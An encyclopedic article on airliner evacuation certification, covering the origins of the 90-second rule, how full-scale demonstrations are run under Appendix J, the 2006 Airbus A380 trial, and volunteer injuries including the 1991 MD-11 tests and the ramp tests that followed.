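# Aircraft evacuation certification: full-scale demonstrations and certification by analysis

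## The 90-second rule and where it came from

Aircraft evacuation certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows a regulator that everyone aboard a new airliner can get out quickly in an emergency. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. EASA's equivalent of the FAA rule is CS 25.803. A manufacturer must satisfy the rule to obtain type certification, the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. Airlines need a separate approval for their operations, including crew training and emergency procedures.

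In the United States, section 25.803(c) of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to airplanes that seat more than 44 passengers. The manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers, plus the crew required by the operating rules, can get from the airplane to the ground within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions. Manufacturers normally do this with a full-scale demonstration, in which volunteers fill the cabin and are timed as they leave it, while official observers watch. Appendix J to the airworthiness rules sets the conditions, which include darkness and the use of only half the exits. The FAA may instead accept a combination of analysis and testing, known as certification by analysis, if it finds that the data are equivalent to what a demonstration would give.

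Most airliner exits come in pairs, one on each side of the cabin, and a demonstration uses one exit of each pair. The main doors of a jet are too high to jump from, so each has an assist means, usually an inflatable slide that deploys when someone opens the door in an emergency. Overwing exits lead onto the wing, and people slide or climb down from there.

### The airlines' two-minute test

The FAA introduced the first timed requirement in *Regulations, Procedures, and Equipment for Passenger Emergency Evacuation* (1965), eight months before a crash at Salt Lake City in November 1965. Short histories of the rule tend to start with that crash, including the one in *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020), by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General.

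The FAA had been working on it since 1963. Accident reports showed that many passengers survived the impact but died of asphyxiation because they could not get out. Four survivable airline accidents between 1960 and 1963 had left 106 people dead and 137 alive, and the FAA believed that more would have lived with proper briefing or direction. Trial evacuations had also exposed faults in equipment, procedures and training.

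The 1965 rule required airlines to show that they could empty each type of airplane they flew with more than 44 seats, fully loaded, within two minutes and through no more than half the exits. They had to show this for both an aborted takeoff and a crash landing with the wheels up. Airlines that flew long distances over water also had to demonstrate a ditching, but without a time limit, because passengers usually have warning of a ditching and fire rarely follows one.

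The FAA first proposed to test airplanes of all sizes, then set a threshold of 44 seats because smaller airplanes had short cabins, the crew were never far away, and past evacuations had gone fairly smoothly. It also rejected a suggestion to put smoke in the cabin because it thought this would excite the volunteers and put them in danger.

One airline asked for a 90-second limit. The FAA chose two minutes after considering how fast fires had developed in accidents and what existing aircraft could practically achieve.

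### Salt Lake City and the manufacturers' test

The airlines had until October 6, 1965, to carry out their demonstrations. On November 11, United Airlines Flight 227, a Boeing 727, hit the ground 335 feet short of the runway at Salt Lake City. The main landing gear sheared off and ruptured fuel lines under the cabin floor, and the airplane was on fire before it stopped sliding. Of the 85 passengers, 43 died, and all six crew members survived.

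The investigators concluded that no passenger had suffered an impact injury that would have prevented escape. The FAA's *Boeing Model 727-22*, a later account of the accident, describes what went wrong in the cabin. Flight attendants then sat wherever seats were free. Passengers crowded against the main door so tightly that the attendant could not open it, and the flight engineer had to come out of the cockpit to open it. A passenger opened the galley door but did not know how to deploy its slide. An off-duty flight attendant told him how once both were outside.

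Fires after a landing at Denver in 1961 and an abandoned takeoff at Rome in 1964 had already persuaded the FAA that its evacuation rules were inadequate. The Salt Lake City accident sped up the work. The agency set up a task force in January 1966, held two conferences that spring, and published a proposal in July, *Crashworthiness and Passenger Evacuation* (1966).

Manufacturers had never had to time an evacuation. The airworthiness rules specified exits and equipment in detail, and regulators had assumed that an airplane with all the required parts would empty fast enough. The FAA now said that experience had shown otherwise. Evacuation time varied considerably with how the parts worked together, and the agency expected it to vary more on the larger airplanes then in development. It therefore proposed requiring manufacturers, before type certification, to demonstrate a full evacuation within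 90 seconds, and lowering the airlines' limit to match.

The final rule, the FAA's *Crashworthiness and Passenger Evacuation Standards; Transport Category Airplanes* (1967), took effect on October 24, 1967. It required "actual demonstration" and timed the evacuation until the last person, including crew, had reached the ground. Manufacturers had to use the exits on one side of the airplane. One commenter wanted them to be able to choose any half of the exits, as airlines could, but the agency preferred a single side because the test would then include every required type of exit.

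### One test for the aircraft and the crew

From 1967, there were two demonstrations with the same time limit. The manufacturer's showed what the airplane could do, while the airline's showed whether its crews could carry out its procedures and whether it had given each crew member a realistic job.

Some commenters wanted to leave all testing to the airlines, and others wanted manufacturers to work under the airlines' conditions. The FAA rejected both proposals. It argued that evacuation capability depends largely on an aircraft's design, so the agency had to check that capability before approving the design. But a manufacturer had no airline training program or operating procedures to prove, so its "crew" could be anyone who knew how the exits and emergency equipment worked.

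Manufacturers and airlines had separate test conditions for eleven years. According to the FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), a guidance circular for manufacturers, the agency rewrote the manufacturers' conditions in December 1978 to match those for airlines, so that one demonstration could satisfy both rules. The same amendment made certification by analysis possible for new designs. From January 1982 an airline could rely on a demonstration by the manufacturer or another airline instead of running its own. The airline must still run a partial test without passengers, in which its crew has to open half the exits and have usable slides within 15 seconds. The FAA moved the conditions for the full test into Appendix J in 1990.

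Under the current guidance, a full-scale demonstration always assesses the airplane. It also assesses crew training and procedures if the manufacturer asks for it to count toward the airline rule. The FAA warns that changes to flight attendant training made for such a test are likely to become mandatory for every US airline that flies the type. Assessing the airplane and crew together also makes the result harder to interpret, because a time of 85 seconds may reflect good doors and slides or a well-drilled crew, and the total time alone does not show which.

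### Why 90 seconds

A common explanation is that 90 seconds is how long people can survive in a burning cabin. According to Asia Business Daily's *The '90-Second Rule' Gaining Attention After Japanese Passenger Plane Accident*, an aircraft on fire can withstand only 90 seconds because that is when the fire reaches flashover, the point at which flames suddenly engulf the whole cabin.

The rulemaking record does not support this. The FAA's stated reason in 1966 was that slides that deployed and inflated automatically had come into use since the two-minute rule, and in some cases had cut evacuation times by 30 seconds or more. Subtracting 30 seconds from the two-minute limit gives 90 seconds. The agency was confident enough in that reduction that if an airplane had met the two-minute limit with the old slides, the airline did not have to show that it could meet the 90-second limit with the new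 ones.

The 1967 rule let an airline keep using the two-minute limit when it introduced a type of airplane that did not yet have the new slides, until the equipment became compulsory. This exception would make little sense if 90 seconds were a limit on survival, because fire would not have burned more slowly in those cabins.

Some commenters called the figure too long and others too short. The FAA replied that numerous demonstrations had shown it to be "reasonable at the present", and that it would consider changes as better equipment reduced evacuation times. The agency has not changed the figure since.

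The speed of past cabin fires was one of the two considerations behind the original two-minute limit, and the 90-second limit still reflects that judgment. But it was a judgment about accidents in general, and the reasons published in 1966 and 1967 include no measurement of how long a burning cabin remains survivable. No single measurement could settle that, because the time to flashover depends on the size of the fire, how it enters the cabin and what the cabin is made of.

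Later fire research has tried to increase the time available for escape. The FAA's *About the Fire Safety Branch* lists this and faster evacuation as separate goals for fires after a crash. After a fatal cabin fire in 1983, the agency introduced flammability requirements for seat cushions. The FAA (2003) later tightened the standards for cabin insulation, partly to keep an outside fire from entering as quickly and give people longer to leave. The evacuation limit stayed at 90 seconds throughout, although these improvements would have been grounds for raising it if it were a survival time.

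*Prof. Galea Warns* (2014), a summary of the conclusions of evacuation modeler Edwin Galea, goes further and calls the 90-second rule arbitrary. It recommends computer simulations that combine the spread of fire with the movement of people. The number is probably arbitrary as a statement about fire, but it had a basis in tests as a measure of how quickly people could evacuate a well-equipped airliner of the late 1960s.

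### Exit rules that limit the number of seats

The timed test supplemented the older design rules. An airplane has to meet both, and the rules on exits separately limit the number of seats.

The 1967 rule defined exit types by size and position. It kept an existing table of required exits for cabins of up to 179 passengers. In larger cabins, each additional exit pair allowed a fixed number of extra seats.

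| Exit type | Minimum opening, width by height (inches) | Seats allowed per additional pair, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 42 by 72 | 100 |
| Type I | 24 by 48 | 45 |
| Type II | 20 by 44 | 40 |
| Type III (over the wing) | 20 by 36 | 35 |

The Type A exit was a new category. Manufacturers of the coming wide-body jets wanted doors that two people could go through side by side, and tests suggested that such a door could handle more people than two Type I exits together. The FAA set the credit at 100 seats, which was 85 percent of the capacity measured in tests and implies a measured figure of about 118. It also set conditions for aisles, passageways and slides, since a wide door helps little if passengers reach it in single file. In the same rule, the FAA dropped a plan to make Type I exits a foot taller because its tests had found that the extra height did not materially improve the flow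 of people.

Exits must also be spread through the cabin as evenly as is practical, because a passenger's chance of escape depends on how near the closest exit is. According to the travel blog Stuck at the Airport, Boeing proposed in 1984 to remove a pair of doors from the 747 to make room for more seats, and pilots and flight attendants objected. The dispute led to a firmer rule that neighboring exits on the same side of a deck may be no more than 60 feet apart.

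A fast evacuation does not raise the seat limit set by an airplane's exits. Four pairs of Type A exits now allow at most 440 passenger seats, according to an example in the FAA's 2012 guidance. If 460 volunteers left such an airplane in 80 seconds, the manufacturer could still certify only 440 seats. It could not certify even 440 if that many people could not all leave in time.

### A benchmark, not a forecast

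The FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (1995) describes the 90-second test as a measure of evacuation capability "under a consistent set of prescribed conditions". The agency added that the test was not meant to show that everyone could escape in every conceivable emergency, and it does not present 90 seconds as a prediction of how long a real evacuation will take. In 1967 it had already said that it did not intend to make manufacturers simulate actual crash conditions.

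The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, called the demonstration a "benchmark" in *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993). Every manufacturer faces the same task and the same time limit, so the FAA can compare a new cabin with those it has already approved. The conditions do not have to resemble an accident for that purpose, and in some respects they do not. For example, the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* notes that the volunteers know an evacuation is coming, and reports finding no test in which both exits of a pair were unusable.

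The test conditions have to be the same each time, but the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that they were. Some conditions were open to interpretation, such as how much light still counts as the dark of night. Human behavior also varies from one group of volunteers to the next, and a manufacturer normally runs the test only as often as required. A single trial gives no margin of error, so it would not show whether an airplane that emptied in 88 seconds with one group might take 92 with another.

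A pass also shows only that the design meets the same minimum as earlier ones. It does not measure the airplane's overall safety or the contribution of any one part of the evacuation system. Manufacturers have little reason to beat the time limit by a wide margin. Airlines want seats, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that commercial pressure favors the largest number of passengers the limit will allow.

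## How a full-scale demonstration is run and judged

The US test conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25*, a list of 19 paragraphs that the FAA last amended in 2004. The FAA's 2012 circular explains how to apply them. A manufacturer may propose another method, but the agency wrote the circular to make demonstrations as comparable as practical. EASA accepts the relevant parts of the circular, and its Appendix J differs from the American one in only a few places.

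### The plan and the cabin

Once the FAA decides that an airplane needs a full-scale demonstration, the manufacturer writes a plan covering the time and place, the layout of the airplane and the training the crew will receive. The FAA reviews the plan, asks for any changes, approves it and arranges for its staff to attend.

The manufacturer builds the test cabin with the narrowest aisles, cross-aisles and passageways that it wants approved, even if this means combining features of several interiors. The result does not have to match a layout that any airline will fly. A roomier cabin should be no slower to evacuate, but if the manufacturer later wants tighter clearances, it may have to supply more evidence. Other parts of the cabin can be crude, with mockups in place of galleys, for example. Six people may sit in a row built for five if they fit and each has a seat belt. The FAA approves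 this layout too, and the manufacturer must describe it in enough detail for an inspector to check the finished cabin against it.

The airplane stands level on its landing gear, with all its emergency equipment installed and its internal doors and curtains set for takeoff. Staff place carry-on baggage, blankets and pillows in the aisles and near the exits as minor obstructions. Appendix J calls for about half the average amount of these items, which under the FAA's guidance means roughly one small bag per seat row in each aisle and one pillow or blanket for every two rows. The bags contain clothes or newspaper. Staff should put these items out after the safety briefing, so that the cabin looks normal until then.

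### The volunteers

Volunteers fill every passenger seat for which the manufacturer wants approval. At least 40 percent of them must be female, at least 35 percent must be over 50, and at least 15 percent must be women over 50. Passengers also carry three dolls the size and weight of two-year-olds, which do not count toward the passenger total.

This mix dates from 1993. The previous one required at least 30 percent women, at least 5 percent people over 60, and between 5 and 10 percent children under 12. According to the FAA's *Miscellaneous Changes to Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures, Exit Handle Illumination Requirements* (1993), the agency dropped it because older volunteers ran a high risk of broken bones and using children violated labor laws in many states.

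The FAA had already been accepting substitute passenger mixes. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* reproduces one from a 1989 circular that replaced the over-60s with a larger group aged 51 to 60. For the new rule, the agency looked at surveys of airline passengers and tests of how quickly groups of different ages and sexes could evacuate. A manufacturer can still use a different mix if it can show that the group would evacuate no faster than one that follows the rule. The volunteers may still not resemble the passengers on a real flight.

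Volunteers must be in "normal health", which the FAA takes to mean having no condition that could affect the result or make an injury more likely. They cannot have taken part in a similar demonstration in the past six months, and the manufacturer may not rehearse the demonstration with them or describe it to them. Crew members, mechanics and trainers who work with the airplane cannot be passengers. The FAA's guidance also excludes people who have designed escape systems, developed evacuation training or run earlier demonstrations. Other employees of the manufacturer may take part but may not sit next to an exit.

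Before they agree to take part, volunteers learn the purpose of the demonstration and how they might get hurt. The FAA suggests warning them that others may push them out if they stop at an exit. But the manufacturer should not tell them the time limit or what proportion of the exits will work.

Seating should be random. Volunteers can simply choose their own seats, although FAA observers may move them.

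### The crew

The demonstration uses the minimum number of crew that the operating rules allow for that number of seats. The manufacturer provides more crew members than needed and the FAA picks who will work, which makes it harder to staff the cabin with the best performers.

If the manufacturer also wants the result to count toward the airline rule, the flight attendants must be people who regularly work on airline flights. Instructors, supervisors and union safety representatives do not qualify, because they may know more about evacuation demonstrations than the average attendant. The attendants can learn to open a new model's doors and manage its passengers. They should not train for the test's specific conditions, and the manufacturer must give the FAA a record of any special preparation.

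The manufacturer also has a reason to keep the training short, because airlines that rely on the demonstration have to match that training. The FAA's *Crewmember Training for Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations*, a bulletin for the inspectors who oversee airlines, requires attendants qualifying on the airplane to open a door ten times if the demonstration crew practiced opening it ten times.

Pilots must get out too, but since 1993 they have not been allowed to help in the cabin. In a real emergency they may be busy shutting down engines, or they may be injured or already outside. One commenter proposed letting them help after a fixed delay, but the FAA rejected this because in some evacuations no pilot had been able to help. In a demonstration, the pilots wait as long as their emergency checklist would take and then leave through an exit near the cockpit.

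### Hiding the exits

The manufacturer proposes which exits to use, and the regulator has to approve them. They must include one exit from each pair and at least one exit at floor level. Exits that are not part of a pair, such as those in the tail, stay shut even if the manufacturer has been allowed extra seats for them. When the FAA revised Appendix J in 2004, a commenter asked it to require the slowest combination of exits. The FAA declined because this would have made the standard stricter.

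Neither the passengers nor the crew are allowed to know in advance which exits will work, so much of the preparation goes into removing clues. If they knew, volunteers could head straight for a working door, and attendants would not have to check whether their own exits were usable.

Safety mats on the ground could show participants which exits will work, so the FAA advises manufacturers to cover the windows and to bring people aboard through a tunnel or otherwise block their view. The covers also keep outside light out of the cabin. The manufacturer installs slides even at the exits that will stay shut, because participants could identify those exits by a missing slide. For the same reason, it may have to put a camera at every exit.

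The unused exits need a mechanical block that nobody can notice before trying the door. The block also has to be strong, because a crew member or passenger may pull hard on the door, and opening it would probably invalidate the demonstration. Sometimes staff can block an exit only after boarding, when the attendants might hear them, so an FAA observer can move the attendants to another part of the cabin until the work is finished.

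Since 2004 the US rules have also allowed the manufacturer to open the exits and inflate the slides before the start, a safety measure that grew out of two failed tests of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 in 1991. The manufacturer then has to add back the time an attendant would need to open the door and wait for the slide. It measures this exit preparation time in separate tests, and can then make each exit available only after a suitable delay.

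The FAA also wants the method to account for the line of people that would have formed while the slide was inflating, because a line affects how quickly the first people leave. The agency must agree to the method in advance. If the manufacturer cannot find a satisfactory one, it has to start the demonstration with the slides packed. EASA's Appendix J does not include the option of starting with the slides already deployed, and requires every exit to start in its takeoff configuration.

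### Darkness and the start signal

Before the emergency lights come on, the light outside the airplane can be no brighter than 0.3 foot-candles (3.2 lux), roughly the level inside a cabin lit only by emergency lighting. Once the demonstration begins, only the airplane's emergency lights may add to the outside light.

Appendix J used to require that demonstrations take place in the "dark of night", one of the conditions that the Office of Technology Assessment had criticized as open to interpretation. In 2004 the FAA replaced this phrase with a numerical light level so that the test director could see problems sooner and stop the demonstration.

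Some commenters objected that the extra light would speed up the evacuation. The FAA had not tested the new level, but it had compared certification tests in daylight with tests in the dark and found no statistical difference in how fast people got out. Such a dim light therefore probably makes no measurable difference either. The FAA also required manufacturers to show separately that people could use the slides with no light except the airplane's own.

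The demonstration starts without a countdown, when the airplane loses its ground power and the normal cabin lights go out. This should be the first sign to anyone aboard that it has begun. Until then, the attendants sit with their seat belts fastened, and the FAA asks that they not rest a hand on the buckle.

### Observers, helpers and the clock

FAA observers stand inside the airplane wherever they expect the critical points to be, and outside at each exit in use. If a cabin has no room for enough observers, the manufacturer must provide interior video. The FAA recommends thorough video of every demonstration, inside and out, because it can explain odd results and show why a demonstration failed.

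Staff on the ground are there to prevent injuries, but they could also speed up the evacuation, for example by straightening a slide or pulling people off the end of it. Under FAA guidance, they should not position a slide or help in any other way unless someone would otherwise get hurt. If their help made the evacuation significantly faster, the FAA may reject the result, or it may accept the demonstration and add a time penalty at the exit where they helped.

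Under the guidance, staff on the wing at overwing exits with removable hatches can take a hatch from a volunteer only when it is at least halfway out, and they may not encourage anyone to hand it over, even with a gesture. An attendant may, however, tell some volunteers to help others at the bottom of a slide, as long as this is part of the attendant's approved training.

The clock stops when the last person is off the slide and has both feet on the ground. If an overwing exit has no slide, the manufacturer can put a ramp or stand next to the wing, and people count as being on the ground once they step onto it. The ramp or stand must not let people off the wing any faster than they could leave it after a crash.

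The slowest exit sets the time for the whole airplane. If seven exits finish in 70 seconds and an eighth takes 91, the demonstration fails.

### Partial credit and repeats

A manufacturer whose demonstration fails may still get approval for fewer seats. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer wants approval for 440 passengers, but only 420 get out within 90 seconds. The FAA may then approve up to 420 seats. It decides after the manufacturer has submitted its records, including video from inside and outside the airplane. The FAA considers how many crew members got out in time, but mainly why the demonstration failed. If 20 people were still waiting in a steady line, the airplane may have had too many seats, but if they were waiting because an attendant had sent them to a blocked door, removing 20 seats might not fix the problem.

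A cabin with fewer passengers can also be harder to evacuate, because the rules may require fewer flight attendants. An airplane with 201 passenger seats needs five attendants, while one with 199 needs only four. Removing those two seats cuts the number of passengers by 1 percent but the number of attendants by 20 percent, leaving each attendant with about 50 passengers instead of 40. The FAA therefore wants evidence for both arrangements. If one is obviously harder, the manufacturer can demonstrate that one and cover the other by analysis. If neither is obviously harder, the manufacturer can propose a demonstration with the larger number of passengers and one attendant fewer than the rules require.

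After a failed demonstration, the manufacturer must find the cause, correct it and tell the FAA what it has changed before repeating the demonstration. The repeat must use different passengers and a different crew, who may come from the crew members the FAA did not pick the first time. If the manufacturer changes the flight attendants' procedures in order to pass, the new procedures become part of the training program.

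### The Airbus A380

The Airbus A380 has two full passenger decks and eight pairs of exits, five on the main deck and three on the upper deck. EASA and the FAA considered having the evacuation modeled but decided that the airplane's size and two decks made a live test unavoidable. According to Rosenkrans (2007), in *Over in a Flash*, they also wanted both decks emptied at the same time to see whether the slides would interfere with one another. Daly, the only journalist to take part in the demonstration, describes it from inside the cabin in *Airbus A380 evacuation trial full report*.

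The demonstration took place in a hangar at Airbus's Hamburg plant on March 26, 2006. The European authority supervised it and an FAA representative attended, as the Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* reported.

More than 1,000 volunteers turned up for 853 seats. Half were Airbus employees and half were members of local gyms. Airbus checked their agility before the demonstration, which the Royal Aeronautical Society says no manufacturer had done previously. Daly thought the check superficial and unlikely to exclude anyone but the very elderly or infirm. Recruiting at gyms may have done more than the check to make the group fit.

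The cabin crew came from the German airline Lufthansa. Airbus trained 42 attendants, and 18 of them learned on the morning of the demonstration that they would work. The other 24 were enough for a second full crew if the first attempt failed. *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes 14 hours of training over three days and a half-day visit to the airplane. Instructors taught the attendants to shout short commands, match them with gestures and send passengers elsewhere when an exit became crowded. The attendants also studied which doors were likely to have the longest lines. This is hard to distinguish from training for the test itself, since the lines depended on the very dense seating Airbus was using.

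Volunteers entering the hangar could see only the front of the A380. A black curtain hid the rest, and a wall of cardboard boxes blocked the view underneath. The window blinds were down, and the volunteers could not tell from their seat numbers where in the cabin they would sit. Airbus had already inflated the upper-deck slides. EASA accepted this because the doors take about as long to open as the slides do to inflate, so people on the upper deck would gain no time. The authorities chose which exits would work, according to *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006), and they picked the eight on the right side.

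When the lights went out, attendants shouted in German, which Daly did not understand. Daly estimates that a command in English and the signs of a real emergency would have saved a second or two. Daly headed for the nearest door, where an attendant was already shouting that it did not work and directing people to other doors. Daly ignored the attendant, climbed along an empty row of seats and left through the door directly opposite.

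The volunteers did not know which side would work, but anyone who knew the rules could expect that if one door of a pair was blocked, the other would open.

All 873 people, including the 18 attendants and two pilots, were out in 78 seconds. EASA gave the same time when it certified the airplane that December. Rosenkrans published unofficial figures for each door, taken from infrared video that Airbus showed at a conference. The doors run from front to back, and the times are in seconds after the lights went out.

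| Door | First person on slide | Last person on ground | People out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deck 1 | 13 | 72 | 108 |
| Main deck 2 | 13 | 71 | 101 |
| Main deck 3 (over the wing) | 11 | 78 | 109 |
| Main deck 4 | 12 | 77 | 139 |
| Main deck 5 | 13 | 75 | 94 |
| Upper deck 1 | 12 | 74 | 102 |
| Upper deck 2 | 10 | 75 | 98 |
| Upper deck 3 | 12 | 78 | 122 |

The doors handled very different numbers of people but all finished within seven seconds of one another. This is close to the best use of the exits, because no door was unused for long while people were still waiting at another. Once people had started to leave through the fourth main-deck door, about 128 per minute did so, compared with about 91 at the door behind it.

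The times also support EASA's decision on the slides. People on the upper deck, where the slides were already inflated, started sliding at most three seconds earlier than people on the main deck.

An Airbus training manager told Rosenkrans's audience that the attendants' assertiveness did much to speed up the evacuation. The regulators had anticipated that the result might depend on unusual crew skill. According to Daly, they warned beforehand that they might withhold approval even if everyone got out in time, for example if an attendant cleared a blockage so skillfully that another might not have managed it. They planned to check for such cases in the video from 40 infrared cameras.

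Eighty assistants helped people as they reached the ground. The FAA's guidance allows a time penalty for such help, but only a penalty of more than 12 seconds at the slowest doors would have changed the result.

Early reports disagreed on whether 32 or 33 people were injured, and the NZ Herald carried both figures. Airbus said in a statement that 32 people were injured, including one with a broken leg, while the head of Airbus, Gustav Humbert, spoke of 32 slight injuries and one broken leg. Rosenkrans later gave the total as 33 passengers and no crew, or 3.8 percent of the people aboard. The broken leg was a fractured femur, and the other injuries included friction burns, sprained knees and bruises.

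EASA confirmed the result two days after the demonstration. A failure might have had little effect on Airbus. CBS News reported that a repeat would have followed the next Saturday, and that Airbus had said getting 650 people out in time would be enough. Airlines were then planning layouts with at least 300 fewer passengers than the 853 in the demonstration, so approval for 650 would have covered them all.

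The maximum number of passenger seats became 853. The exit rules would have allowed 880 with eight pairs of the largest exits, but Rosenkrans notes that Airbus would have needed another demonstration to go above 853.

For about 17 seconds of the demonstration, crowding on the overwing slide bent its inflated barrier outward, and about six people seemed to lose their balance or fall onto the slide. Airbus reinforced the barrier afterward.

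Nobody moved between the decks during the evacuation, so it did not show what would happen if people from the upper deck came down the stairs to leave. Airbus tested this three days later. It put 150 people at the front of the main deck and 70 on the upper deck, and opened only the front left door on the main deck. All 220 got out within two minutes.

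## Injuries to volunteers and the safer tests that followed

Volunteers in evacuation demonstrations leave through a doorway in the dark and may slide as far as 25 feet to the ground, with others close behind them. Between 1972 and 1991, about one in twenty were injured. The A380 demonstration injured 33 people, or 3.8 percent of those aboard, which was below the usual rate. Many of the protections volunteers now have grew out of two demonstrations in October 1991, the second of which left a woman with a broken spine.

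### The injury record

*Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* gives one set of figures for the years up to 1991. Another comes from a review that the FAA cited when it changed the test conditions in 2004.

| Source and period | Demonstrations | Participants | Injured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1980 | 7 | 2,571 | 166 | 6.5% |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1981–1991 | 12 | 3,761 | 212 | 5.6% |
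| FAA review, 1972–1991 | 19 | 5,797 | 269 | 4.6% |

The first two rows add up to 378 injuries among 6,332 people, or 6 percent. The FAA's review covered the same number of demonstrations over the same years but lists 109 fewer injuries and 535 fewer people. The agency quoted both rates in its 2004 rule, giving its own as 4.5 percent, but did not explain the difference. It considered even the lower rate unacceptable.

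Neither source defines an injury, and the totals include both scrapes and broken bones. The FAA knew the types of injury for only seven demonstrations, in which 216 people were injured. Half (108) had cuts or abrasions, 63 had sprains or strains, 32 had bruises, and 13 had fractures, an average of nearly two fractures per demonstration.

If those seven demonstrations were among the 19 in the FAA's review, they produced four-fifths of the injuries in it. Perhaps people kept better notes when a test went badly. Minor injuries in the other twelve may also have gone unrecorded, in which case the true injury rate was higher. In its 1995 proposal, the FAA said it lacked detailed descriptions of most injuries and could not grade them all by severity, but thought most were probably not serious.

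The records contain even less information about where in the evacuation people got hurt. *Aircraft Exit Injuries*, an overview of emergency evacuations in general, places most causes of injury on or just below the slide. People burn their skin on its surface, hit the ground at the bottom, fall forward onto the pavement, or hurt themselves helping others off. More than 80 percent of reported slide injuries are minor, and the worst evacuation injuries come from jumping out of exits or off wings. The abrasions, sprains and fractures in the FAA's list fit this pattern. In at least two demonstrations someone left the airplane before the slide was ready, though neither person was seriously injured.

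Better records exist for some later research trials. *Access-to-Egress II* (Corbett, McLean and Whinnery, 2003) reported on 2,544 people who each went through a small overwing exit four times. Fifty-eight were hurt, 11 of them seriously. That is 2.3 percent of the people and about 0.6 percent of the 10,176 trips through the exit. The rate per trip is roughly a tenth of the rate in certification demonstrations, but the comparison is loose because most people in an airliner demonstration go down a slide from a much higher door.

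Of the 58 injuries, 40 happened in the high-motivation trials, where subjects had more reason to hurry. The way flight attendants managed people also affected the number of injuries, and the researchers changed their procedures halfway through the study to reduce it. A certification test also depends on people hurrying, so making it gentler could make it a poorer measure of how fast an airplane can be evacuated.

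### The MD-11 tests of October 1991

McDonnell Douglas wanted approval to put 410 passenger seats in its MD-11, a wide-body jet that normally had 287. On October 26, 1991, it ran two demonstrations in a darkened hangar in Long Beach, California, each with 410 passengers and 11 crew members.

Most of the volunteers worked for the company. To find enough older people, it also recruited 54 from local senior citizens' centers and paid them $49 for the day, according to *Jetliner evacuation tests injure 47, one paralysed* (1991), a New York Times report carried by Stars and Stripes.

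The conditions were harsher than usual. The rules then required the "dark of night", and the FAA interpreted this so strictly that it was pitch black outside the airplane. Staff shielded passengers from the glow of the video monitors. McDonnell Douglas had also combined cabin crews from different countries, which the Office of Technology Assessment said contributed to poor coordination among the flight attendants.

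The first demonstration missed the 90-second limit, and at least 11 people were injured, some with broken bones. McDonnell Douglas still went ahead with the second demonstration.

Dorothy Myles, a 60-year-old Long Beach resident from the senior citizens' group, went down a slide headfirst in the second demonstration and apparently hit the hangar floor. The impact broke her spine and paralyzed her from the neck down. Four days later she was still in serious condition, and her doctors expected the paralysis to be permanent. Hospital staff treated six other people for fractures and kept two of them until the following Tuesday. The remaining injuries were cuts and bruises. The second demonstration took longer than 90 seconds.

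Across the two demonstrations, each with 421 people, 47 people were hurt. That is 5.6 percent, the same as the average for the period. But seven of them broke bones, about twice as many as the FAA's figures would suggest for two demonstrations.

The FAA's current guidance calls for manufacturers to correct the cause of a failure before retesting, which would be hard to do properly between two tests on the same day.

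McDonnell Douglas still had no approval for 410 seats. A federal rule called for a demonstration with slides in total darkness, but according to company staff, California's workplace safety agency would not let the company repeat it.

### Replacing the slides with ramps

The company responded with a ramp test, in which people walk out of the cabin onto level platforms or gentle ramps. This removes the drop to the ground, which can break bones. It also speeds up the evacuation, so a 90-second limit would have been too lenient.

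McDonnell Douglas had to work out what time with ramps would be as demanding as 90 seconds with slides. An exit with a slide takes longer to get ready because the slide has to inflate, and people may also leave through it at a different rate. The company measured how long doors took to open with and without slides, then ran ten trials with 100 people each to find how fast people moved through the MD-11's two types of door without slides. From these results, it proposed 62 seconds.

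It also ran three evacuations to test different crew procedures and positions, and concluded that nine flight attendants could manage the cabin instead of ten. Nine was the fewest the FAA would allow.

The certification test took place on December 11 and 12, 1992, with the outside of the airplane lit. Everyone got out in 56 seconds. The time margin, which adds up the seconds left at each exit, was 51 seconds. The FAA's advisers were about to recommend a minimum of 6.2. The whole program caused four minor injuries, although past experience had suggested one or two fractures. At the 1981–1991 injury rate, about 80 people would have been hurt in the ten trials and the final test alone, which involved more than 1,400 trips through the doors.

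The FAA accepted the result for certification. How much it proved depends on the conversion from 90 seconds to 62. If 100 people use a door, and the company underestimated by a tenth of a second how much longer each person takes with a slide, the equivalent limit for that door would be about ten seconds too long. That is more than the six seconds by which the MD-11 passed. A full-scale demonstration needs no such conversion because everyone uses the slides.

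A ramp test can show whether people reach the doors quickly and whether the crew divides them sensibly between exits, but not how a slide performs with a crowd on it. The Office of Technology Assessment, citing a manager at Boeing, warned that ramp tests provide little information about how a new slide affects the system as a whole, even though slides are a major factor in evacuations and their design has often changed. Testing a slide by itself provides only some of the missing information. The barrier on the A380's overwing slide, for example, bent outward under the crowd from a full cabin.

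The successful test also did not show why the earlier ones had failed. McDonnell Douglas had removed the slides, turned on the lights and worked on its crew procedures, and any of these changes could have made the difference. The office treated the October results as evidence that calculations based on good conditions may not hold in worse ones. But the results could equally mean that the two demonstrations went badly because the hangar was unusually dark and the crew poorly coordinated, and that the airplane itself had little to do with it.

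### The working group and its critics

The FAA had set up an advisory committee in January 1991 so that manufacturers, airlines, unions and passenger groups could help write new safety rules. One of its working groups was already considering whether the evacuation rules could specify results instead of equipment. After the MD-11 tests, the FAA asked the committee how to eliminate or minimize injuries in demonstrations, and the committee assigned the question to this group.

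The group finished its report in January 1993, a month after the ramp test. It said that full-scale demonstrations inherently carried a risk of injury and that the FAA should change the test conditions to reduce it. It also said that manufacturers should expose people to a demonstration only after considering every other way of getting the data. In practice, that meant using demonstrations only when there was not enough approved test data to support an analysis of the airplane.

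The group also wanted research on safer slides and a system for collecting injury data. It proposed developing a two-part test, with one part for slides and the other for the flow of people without them. McDonnell Douglas had just done something similar.

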